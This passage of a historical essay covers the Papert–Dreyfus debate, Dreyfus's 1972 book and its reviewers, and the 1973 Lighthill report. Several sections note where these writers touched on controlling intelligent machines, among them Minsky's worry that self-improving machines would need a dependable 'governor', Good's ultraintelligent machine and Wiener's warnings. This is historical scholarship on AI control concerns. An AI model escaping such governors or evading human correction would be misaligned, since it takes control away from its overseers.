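Papert's best objection is to what he called the "unthinkable fallacy", declaring a procedure impossible because one cannot think how to carry it out. One of his examples was Dreyfus's argument that word meanings form a circle, so a machine cannot fix any of them before the others. Papert replied that, by the same reasoning, nobody could solve the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99, since each unknown depends on the other. But adding them gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1.

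Dreyfus had found a similar circle in chess. He thought that to define "danger" for a program, a programmer would need ideas such as a forced mate, which depend on whether pieces are in danger. Papert answered that programmers routinely define things in terms of themselves. For example, the factorial of a number is that number times the factorial of the number below it, and the factorial of zero is 1. To find the factorial of 3, a program works down to zero and gets 3 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 6. The definition works because each step deals with a smaller case and the last case has an answer.

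Elsewhere Dreyfus considered only the crudest method available. He worried about how long a computer would take to search an enormous list, as if it had to read every entry. Papert pointed out that nobody uses a telephone directory that way. Someone who opens an alphabetical list of a million names at the middle and keeps halving what remains will find any name in about twenty looks. Dreyfus was also sure that a machine scanning two lines point by point would not be subject to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make equal lines look unequal. Papert knew of programs that misjudged the lines in the same direction as people do, because a program has to examine the space around a line to recognize it as a line.

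These arguments show that Dreyfus had not proved his impossibilities, but not that anyone could write the programs. Two equations are easy to solve once they are written down, but in 1968 nobody knew how to write down how the words of an ordinary sentence constrain one another. Papert admitted that ambiguity was a serious practical problem. He cited Daniel Bobrow's program for algebra word problems as an example of progress. The program could make sense of English sentences because it treated every story as describing an algebraic relationship. But Bobrow had built in that assumption himself, and Dreyfus had complained of this kind of help from the programmer in Newell, Shaw and Simon's work on logic.

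Papert knew what a proof of impossibility required, because he and Marvin Minsky, his colleague at MIT, had proved that certain simple algorithms cannot make certain judgments about a whole figure by combining local measurements. Their proofs applied to a precisely defined class of procedures, whereas Dreyfus had never defined what he was ruling out nearly as precisely.

### Size and degree

Papert also complained that Dreyfus ignored the size of computers. He wrote that Dreyfus's theory of computation took account of "no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'". He objected that Dreyfus drew conclusions about every possible digital computer from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do.

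How much a larger machine helps depends on the problem. In a chess position with 30 legal moves, a program that examines a million times as many sequences can look only about four moves further ahead, since 30^4 is 810,000. A program that pursues just the 5 best-looking moves at each turn can look between eight and nine moves further. Extra capacity helps more when the heuristics are good. It would not help at the racetrack if, as Dreyfus claimed, the list of facts to consider there is endless. Papert called this talk of infinity intolerably vague, but he left the subject to an appendix that was never written.

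A related complaint was that Dreyfus asked yes-or-no questions about matters of degree. "Can computers play chess?" has no useful answer, because some computers can play chess to some extent. The important questions are how well a given machine plays and what would make it play better.

This objection is strongest against Dreyfus's distinction between checkers and chess. He had written that a checkers program can explore all possibilities "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". Huston Smith, another MIT professor, accepted and repeated the figure. With about 7 legal moves at each turn, looking twenty moves ahead means checking 7^20, or roughly 80 quadrillion, sequences. A machine checking a million of them every second would need about 2,500 years. Papert made a similar calculation with more generous assumptions and still got centuries for a single game.

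Nobody could calculate checkers out completely either, yet Samuel's program played it well. Programs for both games limited how far ahead they looked, and could also limit how many moves they considered at each turn. Checkers is easier because it has fewer moves, but Papert was right that this is a difference of quantity. Dreyfus had conceded that the boundary between his two areas "need not be absolute". That concession weakens his argument considerably, because if one area shades into the other, success at checkers is some reason to expect success at chess.

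Papert distinguished four barriers to building a mildly intelligent robot. "Turing barriers" are things that no finite machine can do, and "theory barriers" are gaps in what people currently know. The other two were shortages of money and of talented people, which Papert thought mattered most because he expected intelligence to require a very large store of knowledge. Stager and Martinez argue that Dreyfus kept mistaking theory barriers for Turing barriers, and they point out that machines now recognize faces, translate usefully and beat chess champions. Their criticism of Dreyfus is fair. Papert was right that progress would take enormous resources, but he was less far-sighted about how machines would improve. He dismissed as extremists the "romantic" researchers who hoped that intelligence would emerge from self-organizing or randomly connected machines. The neural networks that now do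 much of this work start from random connections and adjust themselves to examples, which is closer to what the romantics proposed than to what Papert expected.

### Two meanings of "intelligent"

In his section on the racetrack, headed "Superhuman Intelligence", Papert replied that any person, like the machine, will sometimes do worse than some other intelligent human unless he is "superhumanly quick-witted, well-informed and objective".

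Papert thought that Dreyfus switched between two standards of intelligence. When Dreyfus argued that digital machines cannot be intelligent, he took intelligence to mean never missing a relevant fact. When he criticized actual research, he took it to mean what ordinary people have. Papert accepted the conclusion by the first standard but thought it didn't matter, since people don't meet that standard either. It would matter if it were true of ordinary intelligence, but he thought Dreyfus had not proved that.

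"Superhuman" in this argument means something close to infallible. The ultraintelligent machine that I. J. Good had described three years earlier could outdo every human and still make mistakes. Papert did not consider that possibility or what might follow from it. In this section, he discussed superhuman intelligence only as a confusion in Dreyfus's reasoning. A few pages later he wrote that the goals of AI "are not confined to creating superhuman intelligence". Taken literally, that makes it one of the goals, but he immediately returned to chess.

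### The quarrel over quotations

In the last chapter Papert defended Simon against the charge of hiding his failures. The 1962 article that Dreyfus had attacked reported an experiment in which human subjects followed a set of rules for finding chess combinations. Simon called the rules a "program" by analogy, but the article was not about a computer program. He mentioned in four places that the rules were restricted to checking moves. Four months later he, Newell and Shaw published a frank account of how poorly chess programs played, which Dreyfus quoted elsewhere in his paper. In his book Dreyfus kept the charge and pointed out that the abstract of the 1962 article omits the restriction, which is a reason to complain about the abstract but falls well short of deception.

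Papert also looked up the remark about chess machines that Dreyfus had used to make Wiener seem credulous. Wiener had said in the next sentence that when these machines go wrong "they will go very wrong and commit absurdities". Dreyfus left this sentence out, and did so again in the book. The full remark fits Wiener's warnings of the same year, because a machine that plays correctly for a long time and then blunders badly needs somebody to watch it.

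Papert also disputed Dreyfus's account of a geometry proof. The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had credited Gelernter's program with a new proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The usual proof involves drawing an extra line down the middle. The program's proof compares triangle ABC with its mirror image, ACB. Since AB equals AC and the angle at A is the same in both, the triangles match, so the angles at B and C are equal. Dreyfus objected that the proof was trivial and as old as Pappus, who lived around A.D. 300. Papert showed that Dreyfus had cut a sentence in which Ashby himself stressed how simple the proof was.

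But Papert also showed that Gelernter never mentioned the theorem. Minsky had proposed some rules for a geometry program at a summer meeting in 1956, and when people worked through the rules by hand, they arrived at the proof. As the story spread, people came to say that a computer had invented it. Papert told this history to expose Dreyfus's poor scholarship, but it is also a good example of what Dreyfus was complaining about, an achievement that was exaggerated as people retold it, though apparently nobody lied. In the book Dreyfus changed "triviality" to "simplicity" and kept the rest of the charge. His acknowledgments name Papert among the critics without whom the book would have been "easier to read, but also easier to dismiss".

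### The essay Papert would rather have written

On the first page of the preface to *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert wrote of the "grave social and psychological problems" that would follow from robots like those in Isaac Asimov's stories. He thought that Merleau-Ponty, one of the philosophers Dreyfus relied on, had something to teach people about these problems, but complained that Merleau-Ponty could not tell anyone whether a mechanical arm would move fast enough to hit a ball. Many of Asimov's plots are about what goes wrong when robots must protect and obey people, so the example could easily have led Papert to the question of control, but he didn't pursue it.

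Papert sympathized with "humanists" who feared that technology threatened society and its values, but saw a "vastly greater danger" in giving up responsible inquiry for the sake of comfort. He wrote that the computer's "steady encroachment" had to be faced, and that it was cowardice to hire phenomenologists to promise that it could go no further. He believed many readers praised Dreyfus only because they liked his conclusion. Turing had said something similar about people who hide their heads in the sand. Papert's argument reverses the claim that debating whether machines could think displaced questions about controlling them. In his view, the people avoiding the hard questions were those who took comfort in believing that intelligent machines were impossible.

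Yet Papert did not take up those questions himself. He said he would have liked to write an essay on the trouble everyone has in fitting people and machines into one consistent way of thinking, but he felt "a more direct intellectual duty" to discuss Dreyfus's papers as Dreyfus had written them. The essay he had in mind seems to have been about how people should understand themselves alongside machines. How people might direct or stop a machine is a different subject, and he did not list it among the things he was giving up.

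Papert also asked his readers to consider only whether a machine was feasible. He had noticed that people discussing whether a mechanical secretary or chess champion was possible drifted into whether it would have inner experience or "relate to us as people do", and he warned readers to resist that temptation. This is a sensible rule for testing Dreyfus's arguments, since how a machine would treat people has no bearing on whether anyone can build it. But it also excluded the consequences of success from the memo. Papert said in the preface that he had had to "borrow time from the real problems of robotics" to write the reply.

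## What did Dreyfus's 1972 book add, and what danger did it see?

In 1965 Dreyfus argued that research on intelligent machines was stalling. In *What Computers Can't Do*, which Brey credits with making him internationally famous as a critic of AI, he asked why the researchers were still so confident. He extended his history of their disappointments to 1967 and was no less critical, but more than half of the book is philosophy.

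Dreyfus reasoned that results this poor could not explain the optimism, so some belief about minds or the world must be sustaining it. He found four such beliefs, and wrote that researchers treated each as an axiom when it was only a hypothesis. Without these beliefs, researchers would have no reason to regard the failures as temporary, and he concluded that "the burden of proof is henceforth on them". He was more careful here than in 1965, though in places he still wrote as if he had shown that success was impossible.

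Dreyfus used the example of recognizing a chair to illustrate only the last of the four assumptions, but it helps explain the others too.

### The four assumptions

The biological assumption is that the brain processes information in discrete steps, using something like on/off switches. A nerve cell resembles a switch because it either fires or does not. Dreyfus replied that whether the brain is digital depends on how it uses these pulses. It is digital if each pulse stands for a separate step in the processing. If the rate of firing carries the information, the brain is an analogue device, like a slide rule, which represents numbers by lengths that vary continuously. He cited the mathematician John von Neumann, who had doubted the digital view in 1956, and later work in neurophysiology. He added that even a digital brain might be a huge net of randomly connected cells that follows no heuristic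 rules. He granted that a computer could simulate such a net, so his objection applies to symbolic programs but not to other ways of using a digital computer.

The psychological assumption is that the mind applies formal rules to bits of information, whatever the brain is like. On this view, a person who recognizes a chair has unconsciously run through something like a checklist of seat, back and legs. Dreyfus thought the idea seemed obvious only because "information" has two meanings. In the ordinary sense, information means something, and people do take in information about chairs. In Claude Shannon's mathematical theory, a bit records only which of two equally likely alternatives somebody chose, and Shannon said meaning was irrelevant to it. People who process information in the ordinary sense may therefore not be processing bits.

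A process also does not have to consist of calculations just because a scientist can calculate it. The planets, for example, do not solve equations as they go around the sun. This is a good reply to psychologists who took the checklist for granted, although it does not show that the checklist is wrong. It also matters little to an engineer who just wants a machine to recognize chairs, however people do it.

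Such an engineer needs only the epistemological assumption, which is that all orderly human behavior can be written as rules, whether or not people follow them, and that a computer can use the rules to reproduce the behavior. Dreyfus gave the example of a cyclist, who stays upright by steering along a series of curves, each with a curvature inversely proportional to the square of his speed. This rule describes what the cyclist does, though he has never heard of it. McCarthy, who was directing AI research at Stanford, wrote that his approach "requires a formal theory" of this kind for everyday reasoning. According to *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, McCarthy held that a machine could represent all knowledge even if people do not represent it that way.

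Dreyfus objected that a rule describing what someone achieves may be useless as an instruction for achieving it. The linguist Noam Chomsky had found rules that determine which sentences are grammatical, but people also understand sentences that break the rules. In a conversation about promising authors, people immediately understand "The idea is in the pen," but a program with rules about which objects fit into which pens could not interpret it.

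A program that follows rules also needs rules for applying them. If it defines a chair as a thing for one person to sit on, it needs another rule to decide whether a tree stump at a campsite counts, and a further rule to decide when it is dealing with a campsite. Dreyfus took this regress from Wittgenstein, who thought that people escape it because at some point the right interpretation is obvious in the situation. Dreyfus argued that a computer is not in a situation, so it can stop only at data that need no interpretation, such as the holes in a punched card.

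His case therefore depends on the ontological assumption that everything relevant to intelligent behavior consists of logically independent facts. Minsky had even estimated how many facts a machine would need. He thought that about a hundred thousand "elements of knowledge" would let it behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and that a million should be enough for a very great intelligence. Readers who weren't convinced, he said, could multiply these figures by ten.

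Dreyfus denied that anyone could count knowledge in this way. He argued that recognizing a chair means understanding how it relates to other objects and to people. That involves the shape of the human body, the custom of having furniture and people's tendency to get tired, none of which is a separate fact either. He made the same point about McCarthy's attempt to express "being at home" in a formal language. McCarthy treated it as a physical state, like a position in space. But a man can be at home while he is in the backyard, and he can be inside a house he owns without being at home if he has not moved in yet.

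A defender of McCarthy could improve the definition by adding the backyard and the furniture. Dreyfus answered by pointing to another regress. Whether a chair's wobble matters depends on whether somebody is about to sit on it or only counting the seats. A program has to recognize which situation it faces, and it can do so only from further facts, whose relevance depends on some wider situation. Weizenbaum had proposed to arrange contexts in a tree and have the program work down from the broadest. Dreyfus replied that the broadest context is human life as a whole, which nobody can list from the outside.

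This is the best argument in the book, but Dreyfus himself pointed out a possible way around it. Babies seem to begin with a few fixed responses, to smiles for instance, and build on them. He conceded that giving a computer such reflexes and letting it learn "might be a way out of the context recognition problem". He doubted it would work, because nobody could explain how a child gets from fixed responses to flexible ones, and he noted that no AI project was then trying it. In his conclusion he said he had argued only against programming a fully formed adult intelligence, which he compared to Athena springing from the head of Zeus.

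### What a chair means to someone who is tired

Dreyfus had to explain how people recognize chairs, if not by applying rules to facts. He admitted his account would be vaguer than the theories he wanted to replace. It came from phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience as people live it, and its three parts were the body, the situation and human needs.

Someone who knows how to sit, lean and reach does not have to work out what a chair is for. Dreyfus thought that such bodily skill lets a person recognize the same object by sight and by touch, whereas a computer would have to compare two lists of features. His example was a robot arm that researchers at MIT were trying to program. Two points that are close together in space may require quite different movements, so a person scratching his back does not just extend the position in which he scratches his ear. People make these jumps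 without noticing, but a programmer has to calculate them. Dreyfus also repeated a rumor, which is poor evidence, that nobody had yet programmed Minsky's most elaborate arm to move at all.

The person is also already in a situation, which settles most questions of relevance before he asks them. A chair's weight matters to a furniture mover but not to a diner. The philosopher Charles Taylor, whom Dreyfus quoted at length, applied this to the racetrack example of 1965. A bettor reads that a jockey's mother died yesterday and bets against what past results suggest. He notices the report because he thinks of a race as something a jockey has to strain to win, so anything that might weaken the jockey's will stands out. The machine would have the death listed with the election of the jockey's second cousin as dogcatcher, and would have to check the consequences of both.

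Dreyfus was pleased to find some engineers coming closer to his view. When a group at the Stanford Research Institute simulated a robot, 90 per cent of its effort went into simulating the robot's surroundings. The group concluded that the real world was the most efficient store of information about itself, and that it would be easier to build a robot that could look at its surroundings than to simulate them.

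In Dreyfus's account, people's needs shape what stands out to them in a situation. A tired person in a crowded room, for example, sees the empty chair first. Dreyfus insisted that a list of goals could not replace needs, because people often do not know what they need until they get it. Someone who feels restless may try several things before he sits down and discovers that he wanted to rest. A machine's goals, by contrast, are entries in a table that the program checks at set intervals.

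Dreyfus supported this contrast by quoting Satosi Watanabe, a pattern-recognition researcher, who wrote that "a man has values while a machine has objectives". Watanabe said that once somebody has set the objective, the machine can pursue it just as a man can, but it can never get at the objective's source. Wiener had worried about almost exactly this kind of machine. His bottle factory pursues the output it was set and has no access to the owner's reason for wanting bottles. Dreyfus corrected Watanabe's use of "values", which he thought still made human concerns sound like properties of objects, but he treated the difference throughout as a limit on how intelligent machines could be. He did not consider that a machine with this limit might still be competent enough to do harm.

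Dreyfus gives good reasons to think that human intelligence depends on bodies and needs, but weaker ones to think that all intelligence depends on them. A machine that never gets tired could still learn that people do, and could fetch a chair for a tired person.

### The governor and the "subintelligent" human

In the introduction, Dreyfus quoted Minsky's 1968 editorial in *Science Journal*. Minsky thought people might soon set machines to work on improving their own problem-solving ability. Past a certain threshold, he thought, the machines might improve faster and faster, and people might struggle to build a dependable "governor" to hold them back. A governor is the device that keeps an engine from running too fast. Minsky, one of the founders of AI, had raised the control question in print in much the same form as Good had three years earlier, although Minsky gave it only a sentence.

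Dreyfus quoted this as an example of extravagant belief in what computers could do. He grouped it with HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, on which Minsky had been technical consultant, and a *Life* article quoting scientists who predicted a machine of average human intelligence within three to fifteen years. He then returned to Simon's 1957 predictions. Fourteen years had passed, he wrote, and people were now hearing that robots might soon be "difficult to control", so it was high time to compare the original prophecy with what had happened.

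Here Dreyfus does answer a question about control with a claim about feasibility, within a few paragraphs. His answer is relevant up to a point. If researchers had been badly wrong about chess, readers had reason to doubt their dates for self-improving machines. But Minsky had also claimed that such machines would be hard to restrain if people built them, and Simon's record has no bearing on that. The passage is mixed evidence for the displacement claim, because Minsky, a founder of the field, raised the question of control and Dreyfus, its critic, changed the subject.

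At the end of his chapter on needs, Dreyfus warned that the risk is "not the advent of super-intelligent computers, but of subintelligent human beings". He argued that cultural revolutions such as the rise of Greek philosophy and of Christianity had changed human nature, and that people may now come to think of themselves as digital devices, on the model supplied by AI. Since he had already made the case that machines cannot become like human beings, he concluded that the two could come to resemble each other only if human beings became more like machines. He thought this had already begun in psychology and the social sciences, where researchers increasingly treated people as objects governed by fixed values and explicit rules.

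Dreyfus's view of the danger depended on his belief that he had shown digital computers to be incapable of ordinary intelligence. Without that belief, he could not have dismissed superintelligent computers. He also could not have called people who imitate machines "subintelligent", because people who modeled themselves on a truly intelligent machine might lose a good deal but would still be intelligent.

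Even if the limits Dreyfus claimed were real, they would not have justified using "not" and "but" to set one danger against the other, because people could come to think like machines and also lose control of them. The first danger does not reduce the second and may well increase it, since people who have learned to think only in terms of explicit objectives would struggle to notice that an objective was wrong. His argument also offers no reassurance about an artificial creature built from components like those of a human being. He left that possibility open, as he had in 1965, but now said that the creature would need a body.

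He came closest to discussing control in his concluding chapter, when he praised a program called SAM, for Semi-Automated Mathematics, which had helped to solve an open problem in lattice theory, a branch of algebra. Its user could watch it work, halt it when it stopped producing useful results, add axioms and delete distracting formulas. Its developers described this as "human intervention in the form of control and guidance". Dreyfus liked the arrangement because the mathematician supplied the sense of relevance that the program lacked. SAM is also a small working example of what Wiener had asked for, a machine slow and open enough for a person to correct while it is running, though Dreyfus recommended it for its results.

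### Reviewers in the 1970s

The philosopher Bernard Williams reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books in November 1973. He began by saying that some people hoped, and more feared, that digital machines would equal or surpass human ability over a growing range of tasks. Dreyfus, he wrote, aimed "to refute these expectations and to allay these fears". Williams therefore saw that the argument about feasibility was also meant to reassure, but he found most of it thin.

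Williams thought that Dreyfus confused two sorts of human ability. The first is telling what is essential in a problem from what is not. This is necessary for solving a problem, but it is part of what solving one means, so saying that machines cannot do it only repeats the claim that they cannot solve problems and does not explain why. The second is the experience of having a problem suddenly arrange itself in one's mind. A machine may well be incapable of that, but Dreyfus had not shown that a machine would need it. Papert made a similar complaint, that Dreyfus mistook his own failure to imagine a method for proof that there was none.

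Williams also disliked that the argument was all-or-nothing. If understanding a chair takes a whole human form of life, it is hard to see how a dog finds a comfortable one. Williams asked much the same question about simpler organisms, and pointed out that a machine with even part of an animal's intelligence would be a vast triumph. He accepted that the regress of rules must end somewhere in facts about human practice, but saw no reason why scientists could not explain those facts and build them into a machine. He pressed hardest on the artificial creature that Dreyfus had allowed. Anyone who could construct one, rather than grow it, would have to understand how its structure produced its behavior, he argued, and it was unclear why a digital computer could not then model that structure.

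Dreyfus and Williams argued about the book in the letters pages of The New York Review of Books in June 1974. Dreyfus said he had explicitly denied offering a proof of impossibility. He said he had found instead that programs succeeded where a few clearly specified facts were relevant and failed everywhere else. Winograd's program could discuss a display of colored blocks, but Eugene Charniak at MIT had so far failed to write one that understood a single episode of a children's story, which involved wanting, owning and giving. This is a better statement of his case than most of the book, and it was a fair summary of the programs of the time. Williams apologized for not mentioning the denial but said he still could not tell how much Dreyfus thought he had shown.

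John Haugeland, writing in support of Dreyfus, suggested that the brain might not consist of separable working parts, in which case people might be unable to understand it as a system or simulate it digitally. He called this position negative and conjectural. Williams replied that he would not rule it out, but Haugeland had not said whether anyone could make an artificial organism in that case.

Yorick Wilks, an AI researcher, had written to the editors from the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory soon after Williams's review appeared. He was grateful to Williams because people in the field seemed "unable or unwilling to defend themselves" against Dreyfus. Papert had done so, but only in his draft memo. Wilks also saw a possible way out for Dreyfus. Williams had relied on a proof that a digital computer can simulate any analogue process. Wilks noted that the proof covers only the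 class of devices it defines, and some natural systems might fall outside it. He doubted that this would help anyone imitate human behavior, but it meant that Williams's objection was not decisive. Bruce Buchanan, another Stanford researcher, also reviewed the book, and Wilks (1976) returned to it in a journal article, *Dreyfus's Disproofs*.

Neither Williams nor Haugeland asked what would follow if Dreyfus were wrong, nor did Wilks in his letter. Williams had the most reason to ask, because he had said that the book was meant to calm people's fears and had concluded that its arguments left the issue open, which implies that the fears were unresolved too. He also wrote that nobody should expect a machine's mistakes to be related to its successes "in a familiar human way". He meant this as advice on how to recognize intelligence in a machine, but it would alarm anyone who had to supervise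 such a machine, since people judge how far to trust a colleague partly by the kind of mistakes he makes.

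## What did the Lighthill report decide about artificial intelligence?

Philosophers could leave the question raised by Dreyfus's book open, but Britain's Science Research Council (SRC), the main source of grants for university science, had to decide how much public money to spend on trying to build intelligent machines. By the early 1970s it was getting more and more applications from AI researchers. In September 1971 its chairman, Brian Flowers, approached James Lighthill, a Cambridge professor of applied mathematics who was famous for his work on the flow of fluids and had once run the Royal Aircraft Establishment. Flowers wanted an outsider, and Lighthill said he had no previous acquaintance with AI.

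Lighthill dated his survey July 1972, and the SRC published it in April 1973 with comments from four other scientists. Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report* reproduces the full volume. He wrote the survey to help council members who were laymen like himself understand specialist reports and decide what to fund. He made no costed recommendations, and the published version omits his remarks on particular British projects.

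### Why the council wanted an outsider

According to *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025), the two main British groups, at Edinburgh and Sussex, were both asking for money to import expensive American computers, and the council seems to have worried about the cost. Edinburgh wanted a PDP-10, the machine that most American AI researchers used. Michie's department there was also quarrelling over who could use the computers and who should take over the administration, much of which the psychologist Richard Gregory had done until he left in 1970.

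Michie (1990) thought the commission itself was irregular. In *Lighthill 17 years on*, he pointed out that the SRC's own Computing Science Committee had reviewed the field and marked machine intelligence for more support. By his account, Flowers read that review in draft, commissioned Lighthill personally, and never referred his report to the full council. Michie had a grievance, but Lighthill supports him on one point, writing in his introduction that the chairman decided to commission the survey.

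Lighthill spent two months reading, writing letters and talking to people. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) found his expenses in the archives: 39 days at £12.60 a day, or £491.40. Lighthill acknowledged about fifty people, including McCarthy, Minsky and I. J. Good, for their published work, letters or conversation. Michie complained that Lighthill had never asked McCarthy, Minsky or the other leading Americans for their opinions, and had listed them only because he had read their papers.

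Agar also found that the SRC had given Lighthill a preliminary steer on his supposedly independent report. Communications of the ACM's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a historical column that draws on Agar, goes further and says the purpose was to justify taking money away from Michie's laboratory. But Agar also shows that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems, so he would probably have been unsympathetic to a general science of intelligence whatever Flowers had told him.

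### Automation, robots and brains

Lighthill divided AI into three categories according to what the researchers were ultimately trying to do.

| Category | Aim | Examples | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Advanced Automation | Replace people with machines for specific purposes | Reading handwriting, translation, working out chemical structures | Some respectable results, fewer than promised; should move closer to the industries and sciences that would use it |
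| B: Building Robots, or "Bridge" | Mimic human abilities without replacing anyone in useful work | Hand-eye machines, chess, stacking blocks | Failing, and without a good case for support |
| C: Computer-based research on the central nervous system | Explain how brains and minds work | Models of vision, memory and language | Some respectable results; should move closer to psychology and neurobiology |

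Automation and brain research each had its own aim, but Lighthill regarded Building Robots as a bridge between them, whose main justification was what it contributed to the other two. He thought it contributed little, which made him doubt that AI was a single field. He expected AI to split over the next 25 years, with the useful parts joining engineering or the life sciences.

Agar concluded that Lighthill must have taken this scheme, directly or indirectly, from Michie, which he found ironic. In an earlier report to the SRC on the state of computing in 1964, Michie had drawn the field as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, brain research at the other, and a bridge between them marked with a question mark.

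Even in automation, Lighthill thought that ordinary engineering was doing better than AI. Smith's Aviation had used classical control technology to build an automatic landing system, and had satisfied the British authorities that it would fail less than once in ten million times. Machine recognition of handwriting seemed to him "completely out of reach", and he considered the large sums spent on recognizing ordinary speech "wholly wasted". McCarthy answered that the landing system's task was easy because radio signals gave it the aircraft's exact position over a straight, clear runway. A machine would need AI, he argued, to find a dirt strip by sight, tell it from a road and avoid the cows. He admitted that AI wasn't nearly ready for problems as hard as driving a car through uncontrolled surroundings.

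Lighthill was harshest about robots. He reported that computers took discouragingly long to tell simple objects apart, and that it was formidably difficult to give a machine the coordination of eye and limb that an octopus can learn. He also passed on a theory that men build robots to make up for being unable to give birth, and suggested, "tentatively but perhaps quite wrongly", that their feelings toward the robots were maternal. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex who wrote the longest of the printed replies, replied that a scientist's unconscious motives have nothing to do with the value of his work. He argued that the scientific reason for building robots is to show researchers problems they have overlooked. Nobody had realized how messy most visual images are until people tried to make machines interpret the real world without a human tidying up the input.

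Sutherland objected mainly to the idea of a bridge. He thought that B should stand for "Basic" research, whose aim was to discover what mechanisms can produce intelligent behavior, whether or not brains use them and whether or not they save anyone money. Michie made the same point by comparing robots to wind tunnels. The science of aerodynamics connects aircraft design to the study of bird flight, and wind tunnels are tools for testing ideas about airflow. In his view, robots were likewise tools for testing ideas in a science of intelligence, though he conceded that this science was still "at a primitive stage".

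In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, published in the field's journal in 1974, McCarthy said that most AI researchers "lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately" because Lighthill's categories had no place for their main activity. He thought that how to solve a problem depends more on the problem than on who is solving it. A chess player has to look ahead whether it is made of neurons or transistors, so researchers can study looking ahead in its own right. McCarthy mistakenly thought that Lighthill had put chess under automation instead of robots, which suggests that the categories were hard to apply.

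The main question is whether intelligence has general principles for such a science to find. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who broadly agreed with Lighthill, granted that researchers had found at least one, a theorem about searching with heuristics, but he did not expect many more. Lighthill had good reason to be unimpressed by the principles known in 1972, but his classification would have undervalued better ones too, because under it principles mattered mainly for what they contributed to automation or brain research.

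### Why programs did not generalize

Lighthill singled out one general cause of the field's disappointments, "failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion". In chess, the possibilities multiply as a program looks further ahead, but Lighthill was more concerned with how they multiply as a program knows more. A program can form 161,700 different groups of three from 100 facts, and about 166 million from 1,000 facts. If it may have to consider groups of any size, each added fact doubles the number of groups.

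Lighthill reasoned that a program working purely by logic, trying one combination of facts after another, soon has too many to try, and a faster computer makes little difference. The programs that did work, such as Dendral, which inferred the structure of chemicals from laboratory measurements, avoided this problem by using a great deal of detailed knowledge about one subject. People had to supply that knowledge, so Lighthill credited the intelligence to them and not to the machine. The knowledge also did not carry over to other subjects. A program with general intelligence would need an enormous stock of knowledge, and it would again have too many combinations to try. Lighthill concluded that such a program "seems as remote as ever".

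Sutherland and McCarthy both replied that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and used heuristics to reduce it. Lighthill, however, took "heuristics" to mean a store of human experience. Sutherland added that finding out how to express such knowledge in a program is worthwhile, whoever supplies it. He called the claim that heuristics would fail once a program knew enough "almost an act of faith", because nobody could yet tell.

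Sutherland was right about that, but he also admitted that nobody could yet see how to get a program to create its own heuristics. Lighthill had therefore found a real gap in what researchers knew how to do. Papert would have called it a theory barrier, and Lighthill had no proof that it was anything more permanent.

### Winograd's blocks

The best evidence against Lighthill was a doctoral thesis from MIT, and he added a postscript to address it. The thesis, by Terry Winograd, described SHRDLU, a program that conversed in English about blocks on an imaginary table top. It accepted commands to stack the blocks, queried commands that were impossible or ambiguous, and answered questions about where the blocks were and where they had been. Some researchers who had shared Lighthill's pessimism became optimistic again after reading about it.

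Lighthill admired the thesis, including its prose, which he contrasted with the "depressingly turgid" style of most AI papers. But he cautioned against generalizing from one success. A large computer and very sophisticated programming had been barely enough for a slow conversation about a tiny world, so small that the program could settle ambiguities by proving theorems about it. He predicted that the combinatorial explosion would "violently" oppose any attempt to extend the method to a much wider world. Charniak's trouble with children's stories suggests that Lighthill was right in the short term.

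Lighthill was less fair in assigning credit for Winograd's program. He agreed that it was a robot by his definition, and that it had succeeded "to an extent undreamt-of" among builders of hand-eye machines. Yet he credited its main achievement to category C because it shed light on how people use language. Sutherland pointed out that Winograd had relied on ten years of work in category B, including the programming languages LISP and PLANNER. Category B will inevitably look unproductive if all its successes are credited to neighboring categories.

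### Superhuman machines by the year 2000

The Lighthill report treats predictions of superhuman machines as an example of the field's poor judgment. Lighthill wrote that some people were still making "wild predictions" about robots, and cited letters from "able and respected scientists" as examples. The scientists described AI as another step in evolution. They suggested that an all-purpose intelligence with as much knowledge as a human being was possible in the 1980s, and that machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence by 2000 opened up "awe-inspiring possibilities". Lighthill did not name them. His list of sources includes Good, who had described the ultraintelligent machine in 1965, but it also includes some fifty others, so it does not show whether Good wrote any of the letters.

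Lighthill proposed to compare past predictions with performance, as Dreyfus had done, and he used chess as a test. Chess is complicated enough that a computer's speed does not guarantee victory, and computer manufacturers had put considerable resources into it because beating a strong player would help them sell machines. After 25 years, the best programs played like experienced amateurs in an English county club, and masters beat them easily. Lighthill attributed even this modest success mainly to the people who had written the programs' formula for scoring positions. The computer contributed by looking a few moves ahead quickly and reliably.

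McCarthy corrected Lighthill on how chess programs worked. Experiments had shown that choosing which moves to examine mattered more than the scoring formula, because programs usually went wrong by failing to look at a line of play. McCarthy had also bet £250 that programs would do better than experienced amateurs by 1978. He said he would be disappointed to lose, "though not extremely surprised", because he thought programs would have to recognize general patterns on the board to play like a master, and he could not say when they would.

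Lighthill was right to reject his correspondents' forecast dates, since nobody had built a machine with general intelligence by 2000. But he didn't ask what they found awe-inspiring, or whether they were also worried. He considered speculation beyond the end of the century "too uncertain to justify mentioning", let alone using to make research decisions. That is a reasonable rule for a committee choosing between grant applications. It also excluded any superhuman machine after 2000 from the discussion, although Lighthill had never said that such a machine was impossible.

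Lighthill came closest to the control question in an aside, just before he turned to machine learning. Some researchers hoped that programs would eventually improve industrial and economic planning. Lighthill remarked, with an exclamation mark, that it would always be difficult to establish that a program "must necessarily have an acceptable output of plans and decisions". Wiener's bottle factory had the same problem on a smaller scale.

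Elsewhere in the report, Lighthill took a machine's obedience for granted. He listed the computer's merits in chess as speed, reliability and "biddability", meaning it does as it is told. Wiener had warned that a machine's speed can make such obedience worthless. Lighthill also compared a guided missile to a predator homing in on its prey, and noted that armed forces had an incentive to build less specialized machines that could take a far wider range of actions. He mentioned this as a possible use of automation and said nothing about its dangers.

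### Who mentioned the consequences

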